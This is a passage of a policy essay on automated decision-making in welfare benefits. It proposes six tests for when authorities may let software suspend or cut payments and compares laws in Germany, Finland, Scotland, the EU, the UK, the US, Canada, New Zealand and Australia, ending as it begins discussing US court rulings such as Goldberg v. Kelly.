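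Citron holds that programmers inevitably alter rules when they translate them into code, in ways that the public, elected officials and courts cannot review. Brennan and colleagues quote the New South Wales Ombudsman as saying that if officials no longer exercise genuine discretion in practice, the system conflicts with the statute that granted that discretion, and its outputs are unlawful. Staff must therefore apply the test to the statute, not the software.

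Even then, the woman in hospital may lose her money. An authority that wants to pass the discretion test can ask the legislature to remove the discretion by replacing "may" with "must". The decision would then involve no discretion or evaluation, only a check of whether the documents arrived by the deadline. Suspending people who don't reply would pass the test, and the program would suspend her on the same day as before. Citron warned that automated rules are so cheap and convenient that they would be chosen over standards whatever results they produced, and that agencies might adopt policies because they are easy to automate.

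The most practical repair is to have a program count the days and search for the documents, and an official then decide whether to suspend. Brennan and colleagues would accept automating such objective parts if an act of parliament lists them. Where the statute makes suspension mandatory, the legislature also has to add an exception for people with a good reason, because otherwise the official has nothing to decide.

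### The benefit test

Brennan and colleagues treat benefit to the person as an exception to the discretion test, but it can also be a test of its own. Under that test, a computer may grant, raise or restore a payment, and an official must make every other decision. Norway's child benefit already works much like this, with the computer paying clear cases and leaving doubtful ones to caseworkers. The Ombudsman's 2019 guide raises, and leaves open, the narrower question of whether an agency may automate a discretionary decision that it has set to always favour the person. The 2025 edition no longer mentions this possibility.

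The argument for the test is that a wrongful refusal can leave a person unable to pay her rent, whereas a person who receives what she asked for has nothing to contest. Brennan and colleagues point out that every example of automation in the government's explanation of the disability bill is a rejected claim. They think rejections need more human oversight than approvals because of their effects on people.

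The test works well when a claimant's missing bank statements arrive on a Saturday. Making her wait until Monday for an official to agree to restore the payment would be perverse. Letting a program restore it would be harmless, as would letting a program grant everyone a first extension of the deadline.

But an automatic award that passes the benefit test can create a debt that later cuts a family's income. Suppose a program misreads a family's household record and raises its benefit by €40 a week. Nobody notices for a year, by which time the family has received €2,080 too much. The authority then reclaims €20 a week for two years.

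Mistakes in people's favour are common enough to matter. Brennan and colleagues cite Australian National Audit Office estimates that, between July 2021 and June 2024, the system that calculates age pensions underpaid pensioners by A$1.33 billion and overpaid them by A$3.67 billion. The estimates do not separate software errors from changes that pensioners failed to report, so it is unclear how many of the overpayments a person would have prevented.

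"Favourable" can also be hard to define. If a claimant asks for €210 and the program awards €150, it has granted part of the claim and refused the rest. In the first of the five sample decisions, a rise in the state pension causes the rent supplement to fall, so one program gives the pensioner more money and another takes some of it away on the same morning.

A better version would count an award as favourable only if the authority bears the risk of its own mistake, meaning that it could not reclaim the money from a family that had given correct information and had no reason to suspect an error. Brennan and colleagues similarly suggest that officials who replace a computer's decision should not substitute a worse outcome for a beneficial one without clear and justifiable grounds. Protecting families from reclaims would cost the authority money, and it might respond by checking awards more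 slowly before paying them.

### The severity test

Officials have limited time, so it seems sensible to use it where a mistake would do the most damage. In the 2019 guide, the Commonwealth Ombudsman recommends more scrutiny for decisions with "a significantly detrimental and irreversible impact" than for short-term ones that are easy to reverse. The 2025 edition adds that agencies should plan in advance how to correct errors. Both editions apply this scrutiny to the proposed system, whereas the severity test requires a person to decide the individual case.

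This test separates the extremes well. An official examines the file if the authority proposes to cancel a woman's whole benefit, but the computer acts alone when it takes €3 a week off a pensioner's supplement because of a published rate. A test based only on discretion could treat these two decisions alike if the law left no choice in either.

Suspension tends to fail the reversibility test, although it seems mild because the authority can lift it and pay the arrears. In the hospital case the authority did both, but the woman had already fallen behind with her rent, and the payment could not restore her landlord's patience. An authority that classes decisions by what it can reverse in its own accounts will class most suspensions as minor.

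Moderate individual losses can also add up to an enormous total. According to Carney (2026), in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, Australia's Robodebt scheme raised 794,000 debts without a legal basis against 526,000 people. The government had to repay or write off A$1.751 billion, or about A$2,200 per debt. If the department had required an official to review only debts above A$5,000, a debt of average size would have gone out without review. Carney objects to risk-based frameworks in general, arguing that they "misread the welfare domain".

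The opposite mistake is to assign a person to a severe decision that requires no judgment. In many countries, unemployment benefit ends after a fixed number of months. The claimant loses the whole benefit, but if the start date is right and the law has no exceptions, the official can only confirm that the period has ended. Officials given this task will soon be approving lists of cases without examining each one.

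To fix the test, an authority would measure the loss against what the person has left to live on. The woman in the hospital case has €80 a week after rent, so a €20 deduction takes a quarter of it, while the same deduction would hardly trouble a claimant with a working partner. The authority would also add up successive cuts and, before launching a system, multiply the likely loss by the number of people affected. Much of this is arithmetic that a computer can do, but the authority needs to know each person's rent and household income, and its records of both may be out of date.

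### The record test

Many wrongful cuts begin with a record of something close to the required fact, but not the fact itself. The record test does not allow automation based on such a record, which makes it a strict form of an existing duty. The Commonwealth Ombudsman reminds agencies in its 2025 guide that administrative law requires reliable and relevant information, and that the Privacy Act requires them to take reasonable steps to ensure that the personal data they use are accurate, up to date, complete and relevant. The Ombudsman also warns that systems drawing on many sources often leave little opportunity to verify the data they collect.

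Robodebt is the clearest case for the record test because, as Carney explains, it used an average where the rule required the actual income of each fortnight. A seasonal worker might earn A$26,000 over 13 fortnights, earn nothing in the other 13, and claim benefit only while she has no wages. Averaging would credit her with A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those in which she earned nothing. An official who applied the record test would have rejected this method before the first letter went out, without needing a view on discretion or machine learning.

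Suspension for silence also fails, whether the law uses "may" or "must". The rule applies only if the claimant failed to reply, and an empty file does not establish that. The discretion test does not capture this difference because it is based on the wording of the law and treats the evidence as given.

Citron also notes that claimants often tell their story to several workers, who interpret it and type in conclusions. The systems she studied kept neither the details nor the name of the person who made the assessment. A later program may therefore treat "did not cooperate" as a fact, when it is a worker's judgement recorded as a code.

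A record can cover the fact a rule depends on and still be wrong, for example because an employer typed €1,900 instead of €190. The legislature can define this problem away by making the record itself the condition for a benefit. In Brennan and colleagues' example of the citizenship database, the law grants the benefit to the people listed in the database. A citizen whose name a clerk left out therefore has no claim, and the program that refuses her applies the law correctly.

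To fix this, the law should name the real fact, such as citizenship or wages, and treat the database only as evidence, which a person can rebut. The system should record each entry's source, date and author, so that a claimant who disputes an entry knows whether to call her employer or the benefits office. The authority would also have to stop relying on a disputed entry until someone had checked it, because otherwise the claimant's income would be cut before the entry was corrected.

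### The reason test

The duty, set out earlier, to give people a reason they can know and contest is met only if that reason is the one the computer acted on. Otherwise, a claimant could spend three weeks disproving the wrong one. Citron would secure this duty with audit trails that record the facts each system used, the rules it applied in every small step, and the people who entered and assessed the facts. She argues that audit trails would also help at hearings, because an official who can see the steps is less likely to presume that the computer was right.

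Citron and Ryan Calo describe what happened without such a trail in early American benefit systems. Programmers embedded wrong rules, usually by mistake, and the systems cut or ended people's benefits without explanation. These decisions were difficult to challenge because no one could find out the reasons for them from the system.

The test works well against undisclosed rules of thumb. Citron cites *Cosby v. Ward*, a 1988 case in which an American appeals court found computer-generated notices deficient because they had not told claimants that they had failed a rule of thumb. A claimant cannot comply with such a rule, or argue that it misstates the law, if the letter mentions only the statute. Scores cause the same difficulty. Citron and Pasquale (2014), in *The Scored Society*, argue that people need a meaningful opportunity to challenge adverse decisions based on scores that put them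 in the wrong category, and that regulators should be able to test the scoring systems.

But an honest reason can still be a bad one. Suppose the woman in hospital had received this letter: "We found no bank statements under your claim by 16 March, and we suspend every claim in that position." The letter would be true and would give the actual reason for the suspension, so the decision would pass the reason test, but she would still have no money. An authority could make thousands of unfair decisions and pass the test each time by explaining them candidly.

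It is also unclear whether the reason for a decision includes why the person was checked. Suppose two men fail to report the same amount of part-time wages. A fraud model selects one of them for a check, and he receives an accurate letter about his wages, while the other hears nothing. His wages explain how much he owes, but he has a debt and the other man does not because of the model's score. If the authority discloses only the wages, he cannot object that the model picks out people from his district, but disclosing the whole model may show people who are cheating how to avoid selection.

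The best repair is to keep a record of every step, including selection, and to check each letter by rerunning the case with the stated fact changed. Claimants could receive the part of the record that concerns their own case, and an outside body could inspect the selection model. Somebody still has to read the record, and an expert may cost far more than one person's benefit. Citron replies that courts usually weigh this expense against the single case, although correcting the software helps every later claimant at almost no extra cost. For example, paying an expert €20,000 would seem excessive in a dispute over €840 of arrears. But if the same flaw has cost 5,000 people that amount each, the expert has found €4.2 million of wrongful cuts.

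### The access test

In a 2019 guide, the Ombudsman asked, but did not answer, whether an agency might automate a discretionary decision, at least in part, if the person affected had three protections. She would receive advance notice of the decision and of anything that might count against her, could make submissions about the facts and the law, and could ask a human to make or review the decision. The access test makes these protections a condition of automation and also requires that the person be able to reach a human before the money stops.

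The reason for the time limit, according to Brennan and colleagues, is that a review comes after the harm and most people lack the knowledge or resources to ask for one. American courts sometimes accept compensation afterwards as sufficient when no one could have predicted the loss, as when a prison guard mislays a prisoner's parcel. Citron argues that programming mistakes "happen all the time", so an agency that installs the software can expect them and can arrange a hearing in advance.

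The man whose employer reported the wrong wage is well served, because an official can use his payslip to correct the figure before payday. Nobody spends time on the thousands of correct wage reports.

The human a person reaches must have the power to help. According to Brennan and colleagues, assessors must accept the results of a computer tool that Australia introduced in July 2024 to decide aged care funding. By March 2026 there had been 834 requests for review. The disability bill would let only the agency's chief executive replace a program's decision. The institute expects a bottleneck and says people would have to plead with the chief executive. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note Automated decision making* (2026) asks officials preparing such laws to consider whether the person can seek review of the human's replacement decision. If not, asking for a human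 could leave the person worse off than accepting the computer's decision.

An official with full power may also be reluctant to contradict the computer. Citron worries that hearing officers who are impartial between human witnesses will side with the system, and that the law on biased judges offers no remedy because it concerns personal connections. She proposes training hearing officers about automation bias and requiring them to explain in detail why they relied on the computer's findings.

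The access test fails in the case of the woman in hospital, who never saw her letter. To fix this, an official would have to speak to a claimant who had not replied, or try a second and third way of contacting her, before the authority stopped her payment for not replying. Paying 400 such claimants €210 a week for another four weeks would cost €336,000. Some of them would have been entitled to the money, and others would have left the country or found work. Reclaiming it from the second group would create the kind of debts that were a problem for the benefit test.

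### Five decisions under the six tests

In the table, "yes" means the authority may automate the decision under that test. The severity column compares the loss with the money left after rent. For the overpayment, the table assumes that the law fixes the amount of the debt but lets the authority choose whether and how fast to recover it.

| Decision | Discretion | Benefit | Severity | Record | Reason | Access |
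|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rent supplement falls by €3 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | If notice comes first |
| Reported wage lowers next payment | Yes | No | If the cut is small | If the pay period matches | Yes | If notice comes first |
| Suspension for silence | Only if the law says "must" | No | No | No | If the letter is candid | Only if an official makes contact |
| Sanction for a missed appointment | No | No | If the cut is small | No | If the letter is candid | If notice comes first |
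| Overpayment debt | Debt yes, recovery no | No | If instalments are small | If records cover each period | If the letter shows the sums | If before the first deduction |

Every entry in the benefit column is a refusal because all five decisions take money away. The test is too blunt to be a general rule for cuts, but it is still a good guide to what a computer may do without asking anyone, such as restoring a payment.

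The tests conflict less over the wage report than they seem to. A record that covers the right period can still contain the wrong figure, an error that would pass the record test but that the man with the payslip would catch. An early telephone call does little for a seasonal worker whose debt is based on an average if neither she nor the official who answers knows how the computer calculated it. The record and access tests catch different mistakes, so an authority has good reason to require both.

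The discretion test and the record test conflict more sharply over suspending payments when someone doesn't reply. Once the legislature has changed the law to say that payments "must" be suspended, there is no objection left under the discretion test, but the objection under the record test is as strong as before. The record test gives the better answer here, because the new wording did not make an empty file any better as evidence that the woman had chosen not to reply.

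The hardest disagreement concerns the sanction. Under the discretion test, an official must consider whether the claimant had a good reason before the authority imposes any cut. Under the access test, a program may announce the sanction and impose it if the claimant doesn't object, so an official considers only the excuses that people send in. Suppose 1,000 people miss appointments and 300 of them have a good reason. If only those 300 object, the two tests protect the same people, and the access test spares officials from reviewing 700 files. If only 60 of them object, the other 240 lose money they should have kept. Reviewing every file might not identify those 240 either, because a file may record only the missed appointment, and the official would have to ask each claimant what happened.

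## How statutes draw the line

Legislatures and governments have put versions of these tests into binding rules, but in 2026 New Zealand and Australia passed laws that authorise automation much more broadly. A statute is good evidence of what a legislature chose to allow, but it doesn't reliably show what happens to claimants. Australian authorities, for instance, unlawfully cancelled some jobseekers' payments after parliament had changed the rules on cancellation.

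### Discretion: Germany and Finland

Germany's Administrative Procedure Act contains the best-known version of the discretion test. Section 35a, in force since 2017, lets an authority issue a fully automated decision only if a legal provision permits it and the decision involves neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. A margin of assessment is the leeway courts give an authority in applying a vague legal concept, like the leeway examiners have in marking a paper. German courts grant it only in exceptional cases and normally decide for themselves what a vague concept requires. Deciding whether a claimant had an important reason for missing an appointment may therefore take a lot of judgement without involving a margin of assessment. So section 35a rules out less automation than a ban on automating evaluative judgement would.

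Most benefits fall outside section 35a because the Social Code has its own procedural rules. Under section 31a of Book X, an authority may fully automate a decision unless there is reason for an official to handle the individual case. The authority must also take account of relevant facts from the claimant that the automatic procedure would have missed. For example, it cannot ignore a claimant's note on a form that she is about to go into hospital. Section 31a does not mention discretion, so it is open to interpretation whether a "may" in benefit law is always a reason to involve an official.

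The woman in hospital supplied no facts. Under section 66 of Book I, a German authority may withdraw a benefit from someone who has not cooperated, if this makes the facts considerably harder to establish and the person has had a written warning and a reasonable deadline. If the discretion given by "may" is a reason to involve an official, an official has to look at her file. Otherwise nothing in her empty file would make the program refer her case to one.

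Book X also requires an authority to hear people before it interferes with their rights. But section 24 lets it skip the hearing when adjusting an income-related benefit to changed circumstances or issuing many similar decisions. Those are the decisions an authority is most likely to automate, so the man whose employer reported the wrong wage could lose money before anyone asked him about the figure.

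Finland added a chapter on automated decisions to its Administrative Procedure Act in May 2023. An authority may decide a matter automatically if nothing in it needs case-by-case consideration, or if a person has already assessed the parts that do. The program must follow rules that people have drawn up beforehand from the applicable law, so the authority may not use a model that learns its own criteria. The authority must tell people that it decided their case automatically. Unless it granted everything they asked for, they must also be able to demand a correction free of charge, and a person must decide that demand.

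These rules allow a division of work that would suit sanctions for missed appointments. An official decides whether the claimant had a good reason, and a program then calculates and applies the cut. The weakness is that the authority itself decides in advance which cases need individual consideration. If it classes every unanswered letter as routine, claimants will have to show afterwards that it was wrong.

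### Favourable outcomes: Scotland

Scotland's benefits agency automates only decisions in the claimant's favour. According to Social Security Scotland's *Automated decision making*, a program checks each application for the Scottish Child Payment and makes the award if the application meets the criteria. If it does not, a case worker assesses it. When someone moves from a UK disability benefit to the Scottish one, the program makes the award only if the details from the UK department match, and a case worker handles the rest. The document describes the agency's practice, which binds it less firmly than a statutory ban would.

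An authority can also cost a family money by doing nothing. For two of the Best Start Grants, which help parents of young children, the program checks for a current award of Scottish Child Payment. If it finds none, it does nothing more, and the parent has to apply. A parent who has never heard of the grant will not receive it, even though nobody has refused her.

Under sections 63 and 64 of the Social Security (Scotland) Act 2018, a person who was overpaid because of an error does not have to repay the money if the error was not their fault and they could not reasonably have been expected to notice it. The family whose household record a program misread would keep the €2,080 unless they should have noticed that the extra €40 a week was wrong. Scotland has therefore combined the benefit test with protection against the debts that automatic awards can create, which the test alone does not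 provide.

### An individual right: the GDPR and its British replacement

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Stopping a benefit clearly has such effects. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if the person has explicitly consented to it, or if EU or national law authorises it and contains suitable measures to protect the person.

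A benefits authority will normally rely on an authorising law, and Article 22 leaves the choice of safeguards for such decisions to the legislature. The article sets minimum safeguards only for decisions based on a contract or consent, where people can obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. A recital, which helps courts interpret the regulation but is not binding by itself, recommends human intervention and an explanation for decisions authorised by law as well. On the wording alone, a bank's customer therefore has a firmer right to human intervention than a benefit claimant.

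The word "solely" is another weakness, since an authority can add an official to the process and argue that Article 22 no longer applies. A court may reject that argument if the official approves 400 suspensions in an hour. The EU's Court of Justice has also held that a credit score can count as the decision when a lender relies heavily on it. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as a list of conditions under which solely automated decisions are lawful. The exception for decisions authorised by law would remain, so the change would matter less to benefit claimants than to customers of private companies.

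The United Kingdom has gone further in allowing automation. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in British law with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect on 5 February 2026. For most personal data, an organisation may now make significant decisions without meaningful human involvement if it provides safeguards. It must tell people about the decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome.

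A stricter rule still applies to sensitive data, including health information. Without the person's explicit consent, an automated decision that uses such data needs both a substantial public interest and a basis in law or a contract. Decisions about disability benefits will usually fall under this rule, while deductions for reported wages will usually fall under the looser one, although either may leave a claimant unable to pay the rent. The minister can also make regulations on what counts as meaningful human involvement. The safeguards apply once an organisation has made a decision, so a claimant is entitled to have a human review a cut, but not to have one involved before it is made.

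### Verification before a cut: the United States

The US Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act of 1988 is much more concerned with facts. It applies when agencies compare computerised records to check entitlement to federal benefits. An agency may not suspend, terminate, reduce or finally deny a payment because of a match until it has taken these steps:

1. It has independently verified the information.
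2. It has sent the person a notice with its findings and told her that she can contest them.
3. It has waited for the programme's own response period to end, or for 30 days if the programme has none.

The Act also defines verification. The agency must investigate and confirm the specific information it intends to act on. Where relevant, this includes the amount of the income or asset, whether the person actually had access to it for her own use, and when she had it. Robodebt's averaging would have failed this requirement because it confirmed the amount but not the period. Of the laws discussed here, the Act comes closest to the record test.

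The Act has gaps. The verification rule does not use the word "human", so an agency might argue that it has verified a wage by querying a second database, even if both databases got the figure from the same employer. An agency's data integrity board can also waive verification for information about benefits that another agency has paid, if the board is highly confident that the information is accurate. And a suspension for not answering a letter does not in itself result from a match, so the Act would have protected the woman in hospital only if a match had led to the letter and the agency had relied on that match.

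### Level of impact: Canada and the EU AI Act

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making is Treasury Board policy rather than a statute, and it has applied to federal departments since 2019. Before a department launches a system, it completes a questionnaire about the project, the data and the likely effects on people's rights, health and economic interests. The score places the system at one of four levels, ranging from level I, where decisions have little effect and people can recover quickly, to level IV, where the effects are very serious and irreversible. A computer may decide alone at levels I and II, but at levels III and IV people must intervene at specific points and a human must make the final decision.

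The directive's severity test has the weakness discussed earlier. It describes level II effects as likely to be reversible and short-term, which is how a department would naturally describe a suspension that it can lift. The level is also set for the whole system, so it is the same for a claimant with savings and for one with €80 left after rent. A department that has taken enough precautions, such as consulting outsiders and testing its data, can deduct 15% from its score. This could move a system that scored 55% from level III to level II and remove the requirement for a human decision. The precautions may well reduce errors, but they do not make the remaining errors less serious for the people affected.

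The EU's AI Act also sets duties by level of risk. It classes as high-risk the systems that public authorities use to judge eligibility for essential benefits and to "grant, reduce, revoke, or reclaim" them. The people who oversee such a system must be able to understand its limits, watch for automation bias and disregard or reverse its output, but the Act does not require them to examine every case. It also does not cover programs that only apply rules written by people, so it leaves out many systems that cut benefits. The high-risk duties were due to apply in August 2026, but the EU has delayed them until 2 December 2027.

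### General authorisation: New Zealand

New Zealand's Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Act 2026 lets the Ministry of Social Development approve an automated system to make any decision or exercise any power under the provisions that the law specifies, according to the ministry's disclosure statement for parliament, *Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Bill* (2026). CCS Disability Action's *A machine should never decide if a disabled person survives* (2026), a critical account from a disability organisation, reports that the bill went through all its stages under urgency on 28 May, without a select committee or public submissions. The Governor-General signed it on 4 June, according to the New Zealand Parliament's *Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Bill* (2026).

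The main use is a regular review. At least once every 52 weeks, the ministry must check that a person on one of the listed benefits is still eligible and receives the right rate. It shows her the information it holds and asks whether this is correct. If she confirms it, a computer continues the payment at the same rate. If she reports a change, a member of staff looks at the case. If she does not answer in time, the computer suspends the payment. It also suspends payments to people on health-related benefits who do not respond when the ministry asks for new medical evidence.

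The ministry must give at least 20 working days' notice, where practicable, before it needs the information. People can choose how they receive letters and can reply online, by phone or by post. A letter dated 2 March would have given the woman in hospital until about 30 March to reply. She came home on 24 March, so she could have answered in time and kept her money. If her stay had lasted another month, the program would have suspended her benefit, and after eight weeks without a reply the ministry would have cancelled it.

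People who receive New Zealand Superannuation (the state pension) or the Veteran's Pension have two years before cancellation. The ministry does not explain the difference. A longer period costs little if the payment has already stopped, and it spares people who have been ill from reapplying. These reasons apply equally to a 58-year-old on a disability benefit.

The new rules require staff to step in before some automatic decisions to continue a benefit. If a person has declared no change in her income, accommodation costs or disability costs for three years, or receives only supplementary help and declares no income, staff must consider whether to ask for more information before they continue her benefit. The ministry describes no such check before the computer suspends the benefit of a person who has not replied. Staff checks therefore protect the authority against paying too much, but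 a suspended claimant has to ask for a human after the money has stopped, which is close to the reverse of Scotland's practice.

#### The projected savings

The ministry expects net savings of NZ$158 million over five years from a package that includes this law and an earlier one on reviews. CCS Disability Action gives almost the same sum over four years. The group also says the government expects the change to reduce benefit payments by NZ$55 million, but the group links that amount to cuts in Temporary Additional Support payments, so it is weak evidence about automation.

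According to the ministry, the only policy in this bill that saves money is a new procedure for children who turn 18, which saves about NZ$20.5 million over five years. Previously, a caregiver did not have to contact the ministry to confirm that the child was still dependent. Now the computer removes the child from the caregiver's benefit unless the caregiver shows that the child is in education and not financially independent. Work and Income, the ministry's benefits service, promises in *Modernising our processes* (2026) to contact caregivers 25 working days before the birthday.

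Some of the saving will come from families whose child has left school and found a job, but some may come from families who are still entitled to the money and did not reply. The estimate does not separate the two, so it does not show how much of the NZ$20.5 million families should have received. CCS Disability Action argues that a system with a savings target will tend towards refusal. The birthday procedure gives this argument some support, because the authority saves money whenever an entitled caregiver does not reply.

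#### The government's case and the ministry's Standard

Work and Income argues that the ministry makes millions of decisions a year, many of them simple, and that manual processing and duplication delay payments. It says that automation will cover rules-based decisions in which "no discretion is required", will not use generative AI, and will not replace conversations between staff and claimants when these are needed. If a claimant asks for a review, a person will always carry it out. The service can now give people up to 40 extra working days to supply medical evidence if they have a good reason, but they must ask before their current medical certificate runs out, which illness can make difficult.

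The ministry's own rules allow more automation than the promise about discretion does. The Standard, which appears in full in the Ministry of Social Development's *About MSD's Automated Decision-Making Standard*, allows staff to automate a discretionary decision once they have identified the legal risks. They must then remove or reduce those risks, unless the manager accountable for the process accepts them. The chief executive can also approve exceptions. A later government could therefore automate discretionary cuts without breaching the Standard.

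The Standard has some useful safeguards. Before launch, staff must test whether the system is accurate and whether it discriminates. If they cannot remove or sufficiently reduce a bias, the process must include substantial human involvement. The ministry must tell each person the outcome, who is accountable and how to challenge the decision. Reviewers must be human, have the power to correct the decision, and be able to look beyond the automated part of the process. A reviewer could therefore consider a hospital record even though the program had checked only for a reply.

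None of this requires a human to be involved before the cut is made. The Standard also requires only general information about how a decision was made, so the ministry could comply without telling a claimant which document it believes is missing. The reason test would require the ministry to name the document, which a good letter would do anyway.

The ministry consulted the Privacy Commissioner's office before the bill reached parliament. The office supported the stronger safeguards, which include writing into law what the Standard must consider and consulting the Human Rights Commissioner about the Standard, but it remained concerned about the general authorisation. The ministry replied that, on balance, the safeguards reduce the risk enough. A committee that advises on the design of legislation had also warned of the risks of a broad enabling provision, and the ministry says it strengthened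 oversight in response.

The office's concern is justified, because a general authorisation changes who decides what to automate. Parliament used to consider particular uses, in public. Under the new law the ministry considers most of them, applying a Standard that it writes. The ministry must consult and take certain matters into account when it changes the Standard, so CCS Disability Action exaggerates when it complains that the ministry can change it whenever it likes. But these duties do not give anyone outside the ministry a veto. The Law Commission is reviewing automated government decisions, and its review could still lead parliament to set limits.

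In its disclosure statement, the ministry accepts that suspending or cancelling the benefits of people who do not respond "may result in a loss of income", but denies that the bill creates or amends a power to make decisions with a significant impact on people's rights or interests. Both statements can be true only if the ministry sees suspension as an existing power that a computer will now exercise. That is still a large change for claimants, because an official could have decided to telephone them first.

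### Discretion fixed in advance: Australia's disability scheme

Australia's National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS) pays for support such as carers and equipment, not for people's living costs. The Parliamentary Library's *National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026) quotes the government's explanation that the scheme is not meant to be social security or to supplement incomes. Refusing a claim therefore does not strictly reduce a person's income, although some people will pay for the support out of the benefit they live on. The scheme's new law is relevant because it expressly allows a computer to exercise discretion and make evaluative judgements.

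InDaily Queensland's *Sweeping NDIS changes get the green light* (2026) reported that the Senate passed the bill by 28 votes to 12 after the government announced 63 late changes. The bill became law on 20 August 2026. Its automation powers began a week later, according to *What the 2026 NDIS law changes mean and what happens next* (2026), a guide from People with Disability Australia.

The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Revised Explanatory Memorandum* (2026) sets out how automated discretion is supposed to work. The chief executive of the agency that runs the scheme must first write a "standard operating procedure instrument", which lists circumstances in which a decision must always go a certain way. For example, the answer is always yes if circumstance A, B, C or D is present, and always no if E, F, G or H is. Each circumstance must be objective enough for a computer to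 establish. If a case fits none of them, it goes to a human.

In the department's example, a program approves a claim for equipment if the item costs less than a set amount, is on an approved list and is consistent with the person's plan. Otherwise, an official decides. The department concludes that people will still handle "truly discretionary" circumstances. In its example, the chief executive exercises the discretion once, for everybody, and a program then applies the result as a rule. The programmers of the invented benefits system did the same when they turned "may suspend" into "suspend on day 15", but Australia requires someone senior to do it openly.

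Publication is an improvement, since a disability organisation can object to a rule that it can read. But requiring circumstances to be objective does not rule out automated decisions based on a missing document. A computer can establish that no document arrived by the deadline, and a chief executive could decide that this must always lead to the same outcome. The instrument can prescribe refusals as well as approvals, and the department expects the computer to reject claims that would exceed a plan's funding limit or that arrive too late.

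For now, the Act limits these powers to four sections, which concern how supports are grouped in certain plans and how claims are paid. The agency handles more than 660,000 claims a day and could not process them by hand. The minister can add sections through an instrument that parliament can disallow. Before adding a section that involves evaluative judgement, the minister must be satisfied that automating decisions under it is appropriate.

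According to the memorandum's note on "self-executing provisions", no authorisation is needed where the law itself produces the outcome and nobody makes a decision. This goes further than replacing "may" with "must", because when a legislature removes the decision, the safeguards on automated decisions no longer apply.

#### Review and correction

The amended Act gives people several protections. Where the law already requires a notice, the notice must disclose that a computer took the action. People keep their existing rights of review. The chief executive can replace a result that is not "correct or preferable", and can backdate the replacement to the day of the original decision if necessary. The agency must state in its annual report which kinds of results it replaced. On 1 July, the House of Representatives added a duty to publish each proposed instrument seven days before the chief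 executive makes it. None of the Senate amendments listed in the department's *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (2026) concerns the automation powers.

Seven days is hardly enough time to test an instrument against unusual cases. The chief executive must also take all reasonable steps to ensure that the computer does only what she could lawfully do herself, but failing to take them does not invalidate the computer's decision, and neither does failing to mention the computer in a notice. The department argues that uncertainty about thousands of daily payments would harm the people who rely on them. That is a good reason to protect payments from technical challenges but a weaker reason to protect refusals, and the Act could have treated the two differently.

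Edward Santow of the Human Technology Institute, which had opposed automating discretion, argued that the bill would make automated decisions harder to review (iTnews, *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*). The department insists that review rights do not change. Both have a point. The law treats the computer's action as the chief executive's own, which preserves the right to challenge it. But although a person involved in a decision normally may not review it, the Act lets the chief executive review decisions made by a computer. This may do little harm, since she will not have looked at the case before. But she approved the rule that the computer applied, and a claimant who objects to the rule would prefer a different reviewer.

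#### Contact before suspension

Australia's most useful rule for a person in hospital limits when the agency can suspend a plan, and is outside the automation provisions. The new law allows suspension when someone does not respond to reasonable attempts at contact. The House of Representatives amended the bill to define reasonable attempts, according to the department's *Changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026). The agency must try at least five times, using the person's preferred means of contact, and the first and last attempts must be three to four months apart. Attempts do not count while the person is in hospital, in an institution or homeless.

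Under that rule, the letter of 2 March would not have counted. An agency might not know that someone is in hospital and could still suspend her by mistake, but she could then show that the suspension had no legal basis and would not have to ask for leniency. The drawback is that the agency may keep funding the plan of someone who has moved abroad or died. This may cost little in a scheme that pays for support as people use it, but an authority that sends €210 a week to a bank account would risk about €2,700 over three months. That authority could still adopt the exception for hospital stays and make several attempts over a shorter period.

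The Senate also strengthened the rules on debts. The agency must tell a participant that it believes she owes money and why, give her 28 days to respond, and then state whether it will recover the debt and how it decided. The American procedure for data matches is similar but also requires independent verification.

### Australia's unfinished general law

In 2023, Australia's Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that the government consider legislation to create a consistent framework for automation in government services (Recommendation 17.1). The Commission said that people affected by a decision should have a clear path to review, departments should explain in plain language how they use automation, and independent experts should be able to examine the business rules and algorithms. The government accepted the recommendation in November 2023, and the Attorney-General's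 Department held a consultation a year later.

In July 2026 the government tasked the Attorney-General with developing a framework, which iTnews listed as one of five priorities for AI safety. Its stated aim is fair, accurate and transparent decision-making. This commits the government to preparing rules but does not settle whether a person must decide before an authority stops someone's income. Meanwhile, parliament was considering the NDIS bill, so the specific law on automated discretion came before the general law that was supposed to govern it.

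Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced her own bill on 7 September. Her *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026) describes a single standard for the whole government. Agencies would have to disclose where they use automated decisions, give people a fast and genuine right to review, and ensure that a human oversees high-risk decisions and can override them. Chaney says the framework recommended after Robodebt still does not exist. Her private member's bill will probably need government support to become law.

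Much of the bill's effect would depend on what counts as "high-risk". If the term covers every suspension of a payment that someone lives on, the bill would require more than Canada's directive does in practice. If agencies can classify a suspension as temporary and therefore minor, the bill would add little for the woman in hospital. A right to override a decision also doesn't oblige anyone to review it. An aged care assessor with that right would at least have met the person concerned, but an official who supervises thousands of suspensions needs a reason to open any one file.

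Disclosure would be a first step, because outsiders often cannot tell which decisions may be automated and which need a human. Australia's information commissioner examined the websites of 23 agencies authorised to use automated decisions. According to iTnews, only four disclosed that they use them, and none published its policy on how it does so.

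## What courts have required before income is cut

Most statutes on automation are recent, but American courts began deciding when an authority may stop someone's benefit long before a computer could do it alone. Their rulings mostly concern hearings and the reasons given for a decision. European and South African courts have since ruled on the computer programs themselves.

### A hearing before welfare stops

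The US Constitution forbids states from taking a person's property without due process of law. The leading case on benefits is the Supreme Court's *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), which began when New Yorkers sued over welfare payments that officials had stopped or were about to stop. Juan DeJesus lost his payments because he refused counselling for drug addiction, although he said he did not use drugs. Altagracia Guzman said she risked losing hers for not helping the city sue her estranged husband.

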